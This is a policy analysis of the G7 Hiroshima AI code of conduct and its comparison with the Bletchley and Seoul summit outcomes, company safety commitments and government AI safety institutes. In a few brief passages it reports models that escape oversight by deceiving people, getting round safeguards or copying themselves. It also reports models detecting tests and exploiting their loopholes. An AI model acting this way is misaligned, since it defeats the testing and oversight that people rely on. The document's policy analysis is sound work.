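The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by the legal scholars Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), suggests that the G7 avoided a rigid definition so that the code could keep up with the technology. Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups may endorse the code, and all of them are supposed to match their efforts to the size of the risk. The G7 presents the code as guidance to follow while governments work on more lasting rules.

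Action 1 is the most detailed and comes closest to a safety procedure. A developer would have to test its system in a secure environment at several points, especially before release, using both its own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do something harmful. The developer would then reduce the risks the testers found and keep records of the data, processes and decisions behind the system.

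The G7 also listed dangers to look for:

- help with making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software;
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy;
- disinformation and other threats to democracy and human rights;
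- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity.

Action 1 does not specify any test result that should stop a release. The G7 wrote there that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", and in the introduction that organisations should not build or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security or human rights, but it defined neither phrase. If two companies found that their models gave a novice some useful help with a biological weapon, one could cancel the release, the other could add a filter and go ahead, and both could say they had followed the code. The G7 also did not specify who counts as an independent tester or how much access that person should get. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies came closer to defining when to stop a release, because each agreed to set its own risk thresholds.

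Under Action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, act on what they find and keep a record. The G7 encourages them to let users and outside researchers report problems, for example by paying rewards. But it does not define an incident or set a deadline for fixing one. It is also unclear how a developer could comply after publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run a copy on their own computers, where the developer cannot observe its use or withdraw it. The December framework says only that users of open-source systems are not exempt from the relevant principles.

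### Public reporting, governance and security

Under action 3, a developer should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should describe the safety evaluations, the results of red-teaming, the system's limits and its likely effects on society, clearly enough for customers and users to understand. This action is one of the easier ones for outsiders to check, because they can see whether a report exists. But the developer decides which releases are "significant" and what counts as "meaningful information", so a report could leave out the most worrying results. And because the action covers only releases, a company might never report on a powerful model that it used only internally.

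Under Action 4, developers should share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society, "as appropriate". They should also join or set up bodies that develop common safety practices. The G7 named no office to receive the information and set no deadline for sharing it. The action also protects intellectual property, which a company could cite as a legitimate reason to withhold an embarrassing finding.

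Under action 5, a developer should have written policies for identifying and reducing risks, publish them, keep them up to date and train its staff in them. Its privacy policies should cover what users type and what the system produces. These policies could amount to a serious system of internal control or only a document on a website, since the G7 did not say who in the company should be able to block a release and did not require an outside audit.

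Under action 6, developers should protect their weights, algorithms, servers and datasets against burglars, hackers and their own staff, and should store the weights where few people have access to them. The weights matter most because a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Defences against insiders should be consistent with those for the company's most valuable trade secrets, so a company that guards its secrets badly could meet that standard with weak defences. The G7 also didn't say what sort of attacker to prepare for, and stopping a foreign intelligence service costs far more than stopping a careless employee.

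### Labelling, research, standards and data

Action 7 is meant to help people recognise content made by AI. A developer should attach a watermark (a signal hidden in the content) or a record of origin that identifies the model or service but need not identify the user. It should also try to offer a tool for checking whether its system made a given text or image. Both measures apply only where technically feasible, and the code does not specify who decides that. It sets no minimum rate of detection and does not require a mark to survive cropping or rewording. Since each developer's tool need only recognise its own output, someone checking a picture might have to try several tools.

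Actions 8 and 9 cover how developers spend their money and effort. Action 8 calls for them to prioritize research on safety, security and social risks, including risks to children and the climate. Action 9 calls for them to prioritize AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education, and to support digital literacy. Neither action sets a minimum sum or share of the budget, so a large company could probably cite work it was already doing as evidence that it follows them.

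Under action 10, developers should help write international technical standards and use them where appropriate. These could cover testing, cybersecurity, public reporting and watermarks. They might eventually supply the measurements the code lacks, but the action does not name any existing standard or set a date.

The last action concerns training data. Developers should manage its quality to limit harmful bias, and should keep their systems from revealing confidential information. The G7 only "encouraged" them to adopt "appropriate safeguards" for privacy and copyright. The action's firmest provision is that organisations should obey applicable law, which adds no new obligation. The code doesn't address whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted books or pictures.

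In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) found that neither the guiding principles nor the code mentions gender, although both could cover it implicitly through their concern with risk and human rights. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics does set out policies on gender. Because the G7 wording is general, a developer that tested for racial bias but ignored bias against women could still claim to have addressed "harmful bias".

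### How the guiding principles differ from the code

The guiding principles and the code have the same 11 headings. The code adds instructions for developers under each heading, which makes it more useful for judging a company's conduct.

In December the ministers extended the principles to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate". They acknowledged that some of the principles can apply only to developers, and left each organisation to work out which ones fit its role. A hospital that buys a chatbot, for example, cannot secure the model's weights or choose its training data, but it can watch for errors and report them.

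They also added a twelfth principle, on responsible use, which has no matching action in the code. Under this principle, people and organisations should improve their own knowledge of AI and, where appropriate, that of others, including knowledge of how AI can worsen problems such as disinformation. They should also share information about new risks. A school could follow the principle by training teachers to recognise fabricated text.

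### What the G7 borrowed from the OECD and the United States

The G7 describes the code as building on the OECD AI Principles. The 2019 principle of robustness, security and safety already called for organisations to keep track of data, processes and decisions, and action 1 repeats this almost word for word. (The OECD moved the passage to the principle of accountability in 2024.) Actions 2 and 6 also address robustness and security, and the principle of transparency became action 3. The G7 mainly added detail suited to newer systems, covering red-teaming, model weights and self-copying models, which the 2019 Principles did not mention.

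Much of that detail came from the United States. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by leading AI companies. Those that endorsed them include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa. The companies made eight promises:

- to have insiders and outsiders test their systems before release;
- to share information about risks;
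- to protect unreleased model weights;
- to encourage outsiders to report flaws;
- to mark content made by AI;
- to report publicly on capabilities and limits;
- to give priority to research on risks to society;
- to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

Eight of the code's 11 actions have counterparts among the eight promises; the exceptions are the actions on governance policies, technical standards and data. Some of the wording is also the same, such as the suggestion that developers offer "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" to people who find weaknesses.

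So the code added little to what the leading American companies had already promised at home, which helps explain why the negotiation was quick and why at least one of them welcomed the result warmly. Inflection AI praised the G7 in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developing advanced AI* for building on the White House commitments so that they would apply globally. The code was a bigger change for a developer in Japan or Germany that had made no such promises.

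### Can the code link different national laws?

The best argument for the code is about governments more than companies. Habuka and Socol de la Osa start from the fact that G7 members regulate AI differently. The EU has one broad law that imposes duties on many kinds of system. When they wrote in 2024, Canada was preparing something similar, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred lighter rules or rules for particular industries. A company that works in all of these places may have to do the same compliance work several times in slightly different forms. Most companies that develop advanced AI come from G7 countries, so agreement among members would save a lot of duplicated work.

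Habuka and Socol de la Osa think the code could provide this common ground in two ways. First, it could influence companies directly, even without legal force. A business customer could write it into a contract, or a court could consider it when deciding whether a developer had been careless. Second, governments could refer to the code in their own rules or copy its content. To show that this is realistic, Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the code with the main AI policy documents in Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found a large overlap.

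They then suggested how each jurisdiction could use the code. The EU could draw on it when writing the codes of practice that accompany the AI Act, Canada in its planned AI law, the United Kingdom in updating its guidance on frontier AI safety, and American agencies in the guidance that President Biden had ordered in October 2023. Japan had already included the guiding principles in its *AI Guidelines for Business* of April 2024.

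One objection is that the overlap proves little, because almost any sensible law will agree with a text that says only that developers should take "appropriate measures" against risk. The code also allows jurisdictions to take "their own unique approaches" to the actions. Agreement of this kind doesn't remove the duplicated work. If a developer pays outsiders to test a model for European regulators, the code contains no test method or format that would make officials in Tokyo or Ottawa accept the same results.

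Habuka and Socol de la Osa partly accept this, writing that the code's "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility". They want the G7 to add a shared vocabulary, more exact rules on risk management, ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress, and guidelines for governments' own use of AI. These additions would make the code more useful, but they would also bring back the disagreements that the general wording had let the seven governments and the EU avoid, such as who should pay when AI causes harm.

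Several of the routes they proposed have since closed. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, and President Trump revoked Biden's order the same month. Japan passed an AI law, but it is a law for promoting the technology's development and use, as shown by its title in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026). Japan's voluntary guidelines remain the clearest case of a government adopting the Hiroshima texts, and Japan led the drafting of both.

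The argument still holds in a weaker form. The code gives officials and companies a common list of subjects, which makes it easier to compare two sets of rules and see what is missing from one of them, though someone still has to make each comparison.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US non-profit that supports the process, told the G7 in June 2025 that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It wanted governments to turn the principles into enforceable law. Habuka and Socol de la Osa also hope national rules will incorporate the code, so they and the Center differ mainly on how much the voluntary code can achieve in the meantime.

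### The Friends Group

The G7 countries and the EU wrote the texts, and no other government had a vote. Their December 2023 work plan included finding supporters elsewhere. On 2 May 2024, Prime Minister Kishida Fumio of Japan launched the Friends Group, with 49 countries and regions, at an OECD ministerial meeting in Paris. According to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*, he said its members would work to implement the principles and the code.

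Most of the first members belonged to the OECD, but most of the countries that joined later do not. Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined later in 2024, according to the news log of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the Philippines, Senegal and Peru followed in the winter of 2025–2026. Of these nine countries, only Israel is an OECD member.

| Date | Friends Group, counting the EU | Partners' Community |
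|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | Not yet founded |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| February 2026 | 62 | 36 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| August 2026 | 70 | – |
| October 2026 | – | 52 |

Publications by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, including *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), confirm the figures up to March 2026. The later figures come from 春夏冬, who took them from the ministry's lists and counted 69 countries plus the EU in August. The ministry's list includes G7 members such as the United States and the United Kingdom. If all seven are on it, 62 of the 69 countries are from outside the G7.

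Joining the group commits a government to very little. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Supporters* (2025) defines it as "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process". The definition doesn't require members to pay dues, pass laws, report on anything or make their companies follow the code. The Global Partnership requires more of new members, who must first adhere to the OECD AI Principles and then pay each year.

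This helps to explain why the group has grown so quickly, and why the number of members is a poor measure of how many governments have changed their policies. Members are invited to meetings and training, which may matter more than the code to a country with few AI specialists. Few of the newer members have companies that build advanced models, so in the others most of the 11 actions apply to no one.

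Attendance gives a better idea of how much members care. According to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 34 of the 66 members took part in the meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, and Brazil attended as an observer. Nine countries sent someone of ministerial rank: Japan, Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Indonesia, Peru, Finland and Switzerland. Japan was the only G7 country among them. High-level interest seems stronger in Southeast Asia than among the other G7 governments that wrote the code.

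### The Partners' Community

Companies and other organisations can join the Partners' Community, which Japan launched with 16 founding members at the Friends Group's first in-person meeting, in February 2025. Its members include AI developers such as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank; international bodies such as the World Bank; and non-profits such as SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks. Partnership on AI, another non-profit, joined in October 2026.

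According to *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, partners support the spirit of the process and help the Friends Group with its activities. This does not commit them to applying the code. Many partners do not develop advanced AI and would have little to apply it to. Those that do can use the OECD questionnaire to show what they have done. In October 2026 there were 52 partners, but only 31 organisations had published answers to version 2.0, so at least 21 partners had not. 春夏冬 argues that adding supporters to the Friends Group will not by itself produce more reporting.

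### The Action Plan of March 2026

At the end of the Tokyo meeting, the Friends Group announced projects for the coming year. Every project is voluntary, and the plan has no shared budget and no penalty for dropping out (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026).

The first half of the plan covers governance. The OECD, Japan and Thailand lead workshops on the OECD AI Principles and on reporting under the Hiroshima code. Egypt, Singapore and some companies offer seminars. Japan and Singapore also lead a study of how the Hiroshima texts fit with other sets of rules, which includes comparing the code with the AI governance guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Habuka and Socol de la Osa's argument requires this kind of comparison, and the study extends the idea beyond the G7. The study's third partner, Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, plans a working paper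 on how the reporting scheme could fit the way schools govern themselves.

The second half is about putting AI to use. Japan and the World Bank plan an AI Academy to train people from member countries. Companies and international bodies will publish examples of useful applications. The Global Partnership's support centres in Montréal, Paris and Tokyo have a project to set up student communities in poorer countries. This is a more modest role than the G7 had expected in 2023, when it said the centres would help test ways of tracing and labelling AI content.

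In some entries, organisations promise something new that an outsider could check. Adobe planned a seminar on content labels for the second half of 2026, and Singapore planned a workshop on making chatbots' performance and safety more transparent. Other entries mostly describe what an organisation was already doing. Anthropic listed its existing publications on safety and the economy, and Autodesk, which makes design software, mentioned the more than 40 "transparency cards" it had published about its products. The United Nations Development Programme included a goal of mobilising $10 billion by 2035, which is far more than the Friends Group could deliver in a year.

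Only four governments lead projects: Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt. The plan also contains little about the weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models listed in action 1 of the code. The clearest exception is a SaferAI workshop, scheduled for the first half of 2026, on estimating large-scale risks to society from frontier AI.

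## 2023–2024: the Bletchley and Seoul summits compared with the Hiroshima code

### Why the UK called its own summit

On 7 June 2023, less than three weeks after the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima, the UK government announced that it would host "the first major global summit on AI safety". The UK already belonged to the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership, and could have raised the subject in any of them.

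Officials justified a separate meeting mainly by its subject. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, said it would concentrate on two risks from frontier models: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control of advanced systems. The government thought existing international processes could best deal with bias, misinformation and mass automation. It named the OECD, the Global Partnership and the Hiroshima process, and wanted the summit to be "complementary and not duplicative".

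This division of labour was reasonable in June, when the G7's topics ranged from copyright to disinformation. It was less convincing by 30 October, when the G7 published a code whose first action covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The UK had helped to negotiate that code, but the 31 October version of the UK's introduction to the summit still described the event as a complement to work on "other risks".

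A better reason for a separate summit was that China belonged to none of the three older forums. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they could not keep the public safe while excluding one of the leading AI nations. *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, by Huw Roberts and Hüsch, explained why this matters more for frontier models than for other AI. If only Western companies stop their models from helping with biological weapons, someone who wants that help can use a Chinese model. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim thought the chance to include China might be brief.

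Others wanted allies to agree among themselves first. Former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to Sunak asking him to reconsider inviting China, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Japan thought it too early to include China in top-level talks before the G7 had reached some consensus, according to a Nikkei report relayed by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Japan was running the Hiroshima process at the time, so it also had an interest in the G7 going first.

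Sunak hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023). Five days after announcing the summit, Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, compared it to the UN's climate conferences and said he wanted the UK to be "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". Bletchley produced neither the regulator nor the research centre.

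A summit suited the UK's position. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the UK lacks the United States' direct influence over AI companies, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. In the G7 it was one of seven countries working on a Japanese project, but as the host of a new meeting it could choose the topic and the guests.

### From 25 October to 2 November 2023

The G7 and the UK finished their work in the same nine days:

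| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 October | The UK publishes a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI |
| 26 October | Sunak announces an AI Safety Institute and proposes an international expert panel |
| 27 October | The UK publishes guidance on safety processes; seven AI companies publish their safety policies |
| 30 October | G7 leaders welcome the Hiroshima code; President Biden signs his executive order on AI |
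| 1 November | Governments at Bletchley agree the declaration |
| 2 November | A smaller group agrees a plan for testing models; the UK launches its institute |

The Hiroshima code and the US executive order on AI came out on the same day, according to VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct*. The G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) ends with the leaders looking forward to the UK summit. Prime Minister Kishida of Japan later referred to that statement when he joined the Bletchley meeting by video, according to The Japan Times (2023).

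Because the G7 finished first, its members could bring a complete text to Bletchley and ask others to welcome it. According to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), for which the UK government alone was responsible as chair, participants expected the Hiroshima principles and code to "establish a baseline" for leading developers and hoped to build on them. On this view, the two efforts complemented each other, with the G7 setting minimum standards and the summits adding to them.

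### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The list in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes the whole G7, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberate or accidental. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, develop policies at home, support a network of researchers and meet again in 2024. They wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The declaration contains no tests, thresholds or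 reporting duties. It was valuable because the United States and China acknowledged the same dangers in writing.

The declaration refers five times to "existing" forums but names none of them. It comes closest to naming the Hiroshima process when it notes the relevance of "common principles and codes of conduct". One likely reason is that China signed the declaration and had little cause to endorse a code written by a group that excludes it. The UK could be more explicit in its own summary as chair, which mentions the Hiroshima texts, praises the Global Partnership's applied work and welcomes India's plan to host the partnership's December meeting.

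The testing plan was more practical and involved fewer governments. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU met AI companies to discuss testing the next generation of models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the countries as the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

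These governments accepted an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders test frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. The tests should cover national security, public safety and serious harm to society. The governments also planned to share results where they safely could, lend each other staff and work towards common methods. In return, the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) described the deal as "building on the G7 Hiroshima process and the Global Partnership on AI".

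Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants on the final day of the Bletchley summit, but Reuters' *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023) reports that China said it had attended a ministerial meeting that day. When a journalist asked Sunak why China had been left out, he didn't answer directly.

All eleven governments in the testing plan had been founding members of the Global Partnership. The UK needed a new forum to get China to sign a statement about risk, but it arranged the testing with partners it could have met elsewhere. This is defensible because results about weapons or hacking are hard to share with a rival. But as a result, China's inclusion led to a shared description of the problem and very little joint work on it.

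The testing plan was also slow to take effect. Four major developers had agreed to allow testing of their models before release, but three had not yet given the UK's institute access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Participants at Bletchley also discussed several ideas that would each have gone well beyond the Hiroshima code, but put them off to later summits. These included turning voluntary promises into law, requiring developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, letting governments test models early in training, and an "infallible off-switch" for AI used in critical infrastructure.

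### What governments agreed at Seoul

The Seoul summit took place on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders met online for less than two hours on the first day. Kishida again presented the Hiroshima process in a video message, according to *Prime Minister Kishida’s Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2024).

The ten countries and the EU that had agreed the testing plan also signed the leaders' declaration. With China absent, they could be specific about other forums. The text, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), commits them to "supporting the operationalisation" of the Hiroshima code. They also acknowledge the Friends Group, which was then less than three weeks old, welcome the newly revised OECD AI Principles, and list the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership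 among the bodies they want to work with. They only "note" the safety commitments companies made at the same summit, which is weaker than support in diplomatic language.

On the second day of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement. China did not sign, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, although both it and the United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration six months earlier. Brazil and Ireland, which had also signed at Bletchley, did not sign either, and Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

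That text was more specific about the dangers than the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the summit's main result.

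### The companies' commitments at Seoul

Sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI, according to the copy of the text in AGORA's database of AI policies, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out.

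The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. That made 20 signatories, three of them Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, were not on the list.

The Seoul text begins with good practices, such as internal and external testing, protecting unreleased model weights and rewarding people who report flaws. These include, in some form, all eight promises that American companies made to the White House in July 2023. The Hiroshima code borrowed from the same promises, so the two texts overlap most here. The Seoul text then adds eight numbered commitments about severe risks, which have no close equivalent in the code. Each company also promised to publish,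 before the Paris summit, a safety framework explaining how it would carry out these commitments.

| | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises | Nobody; governments call on developers to follow it | Named companies |
| Risk assessment | Internal and independent external tests at several points, covering a list of dangers | Assessment before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
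| Thresholds | None | Each company defines the level of severe risk it would find intolerable |
| Stopping | No systems that pose undefined "substantial risks" | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold |
| Security | Weights, algorithms, servers and datasets | Mainly unreleased weights |
| Public reporting | A transparency report for each significant release | A safety framework, and public information on how the company applies it |
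| Content labelling | Watermarks or records of origin, and tools for checking them, where feasible | Ways to recognise AI-made sound and images |

The code is more detailed on *risk assessment*, and lists dangers that developers should consider, including bias and threats to privacy. Under the Seoul text, each company decides which severe risks to assess, but it should also consider how well its safeguards work and, where appropriate, results from independent evaluators and its home government. The code was written before any government safety institute existed, and it mentions no role for governments in testing.

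The biggest difference concerns risk thresholds. A company that signed at Seoul must say publicly and in advance at what point a risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose that point and give specific examples. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its government where appropriate, and it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed the threshold. The company also promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't bring the risk back below the threshold. Under the Hiroshima code, a company can decide what counts as a substantial risk after seeing the test results, by which time it has already spent money on the model and wants to release it.

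The weakness is that each company sets its own threshold, and could set it so high that no model is likely to reach it. A company could also judge its own safeguards too generously. No regulator checks these decisions, and a company can revise its approach later as long as it explains why. The Carnegie Endowment agrees that such commitments cannot replace regulation, but sees them as a baseline around which an industry consensus could form.

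The Hiroshima code goes further than the Seoul text on security and labelling. Its protections cover more than model weights, and it expects developers to help users identify any AI-made content. The Seoul text mentions only sound and images and doesn't specify how to mark them. Developers concerned mostly with catastrophic risk may consider this a detail, but it could matter more than the thresholds to a government worried about faked election videos.

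A Hiroshima transparency report should describe what a particular model can do and how it performed in tests, while a safety framework under the Seoul text sets out what the company would do with a dangerous model, possibly one that does not exist yet. Under the Seoul text, companies may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details, but they should still share it with their home government or another trusted body where appropriate.

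The companies' promise had a deadline, so outsiders could check whether they kept it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, found that 12 companies, all among the 20 signatories, had published frameworks by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Of the other eight signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing suitable: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

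Most of the leading American developers published the policies they had promised, but none of the three Chinese signatories did. The overall success rate of 60 percent is poor, since publishing a document is the easiest part of the commitments. It is also hard to say how many of the 12 companies that published did so because of the Seoul summit, since several companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, eight months earlier.

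### One dangerous model under both texts

Suppose a company is a month away from releasing a new model. In the final tests, the model breaks into a well-defended computer network without human help. Criminals could use the model to attack hospitals, but security teams could also use it to find weaknesses first.

Under the Hiroshima code, the company should have been looking for this ability. It should record what it found, bring in independent testers and take "appropriate" steps to reduce the risk, perhaps by training the model to refuse requests for attacks. It should guard the weights closely and, as appropriate, share what it has learned with other developers and public authorities. When it releases the model, it should publish the results of its safety tests. The G7 also wrote that hacking abilities can have "useful defensive applications" and might be appropriate to include in a system,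 so the company could release the model with some safeguards and argue in good faith that the remaining risk was not "substantial".

Under the Seoul commitments, the company should check the threshold for cyberattacks in its safety framework. If that threshold is the ability to break into defended networks unaided, this model has reached it. The company must then follow the process it set out in advance. It might restrict the model to approved security firms, test whether its safeguards can withstand determined users, and estimate the remaining risk. If that risk is below the threshold, the company can go ahead. Otherwise, it has promised not to release the model and, in the extreme case, to stop developing it.

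The outcome depends on which risks the company's framework covers. If it covered only biological weapons, the company would have no cyber threshold to apply and would be in nearly the same position as a company following only the code. Critics could accuse it of leaving out an obvious severe risk, but no one could order it to wait.

Neither text clearly obliges the company to warn anyone during that last month. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, reviewed the voluntary frameworks then available, including the Hiroshima code, and found that none required developers to share information about dangerous capabilities before deployment. They wanted the Seoul signatories to report early warning signs to government safety institutes as soon as internal tests revealed them. The institutes would pass the information to their counterparts abroad through secure channels.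 This would give other governments time to protect their hospitals and power grids, but companies would have to trust officials with some of their most valuable secrets.

### Government safety institutes and their network

The institutes that proposal depends on were new. Neither the Global Partnership nor the OECD had engineers whose job was to test unreleased models for the harm they could do.

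Sunak argued that such a team was needed because companies were "marking their own homework" and only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The UK had already put £100 million into an expert taskforce, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. The AI Safety Institute was launched at Bletchley, and its first task was to prepare tests in time for the models due in 2024. The United States set up its own institute at the same time.

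This was the summits' most practical addition to the Hiroshima code, which calls for independent testing but does not specify who should do it. An institute has technical staff, can handle classified information and doesn't depend on the developer for income, though it still needs the developer to give it access. Sunak had ruled out a rush to regulate. Ritchie and colleagues, writing in 2025, note that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the development of frontier models but had not yet done so.

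At Seoul, the ten countries and the EU that signed the leaders' declaration also announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network". They said in a statement of intent that the network might exchange information about models, monitor incidents and create joint tests. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, listed the same eleven as its founders. He added that China had committed to creating its own institute but was not in the network. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

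Belfield hoped that the network and the summits could grow into an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. National institutes would run the first tests, the summits would agree on safeguards, and the agency would eventually check whether countries were applying them. As a reward, countries that took part would get access to the most advanced chips. The plan has the advantage of building on bodies that already exist, but an inspector needs rules to enforce, and the network's members have agreed only to cooperate on science.

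The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK's institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own name in 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name reasonably describes technical cooperation, and governments that disagree about regulation can more easily support it. They can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on what score should block its release, which is the question ministers had set themselves at Seoul.

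### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' other lasting product began with Sunak's proposal, in a speech on 26 October 2023, for "a truly global expert panel" inspired by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Canada and France had tried this idea five years earlier. A week after the speech, the countries at Bletchley agreed to nominate experts, and Yoshua Bengio, who had co-chaired the Global Partnership's group on responsible AI, took charge of their work.

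According to the UK government's published mandate, the report would summarise the best existing research and make no policy recommendations. It would also inform the work of the UN, the OECD and the Global Partnership. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full edition followed in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

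More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and a team of over 30 wrote it, with "full discretion" over the content. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the OECD, the EU and the UN, commented on a draft, as did companies and civil society groups. The United States is not on the report's list of nominating countries, though the list may be incomplete. Staff from the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, form the secretariat.

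The Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and the institutes all rely on testing models before release. Bengio and colleagues report that such testing has become harder. Models more often detect when they are being tested, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability. A company could therefore follow the code or the commitments faithfully and still release a model that it had wrongly judged safe.

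Bengio's report has a narrower scope than the panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018, covering only general-purpose AI, and its writers choose what to say instead of answering members' requests. Governments that nominate advisers can suggest technical changes but, unlike governments in the IPCC, do not approve the text. This gives the writers more independence than the Global Partnership's experts, whose projects needed official approval.

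However, governments don't have to "consider and advance" the report's conclusions, as the 2019 draft for the panel proposed they should, and the disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of those that supported it. Leaving out recommendations probably helped to keep both China and Western countries involved, but it also makes the report easy to praise and ignore. The report also lacks the permanent structure that Canada and France wanted. It relies on a British government team and a Canadian institute, and could end if the British government's priorities changed.

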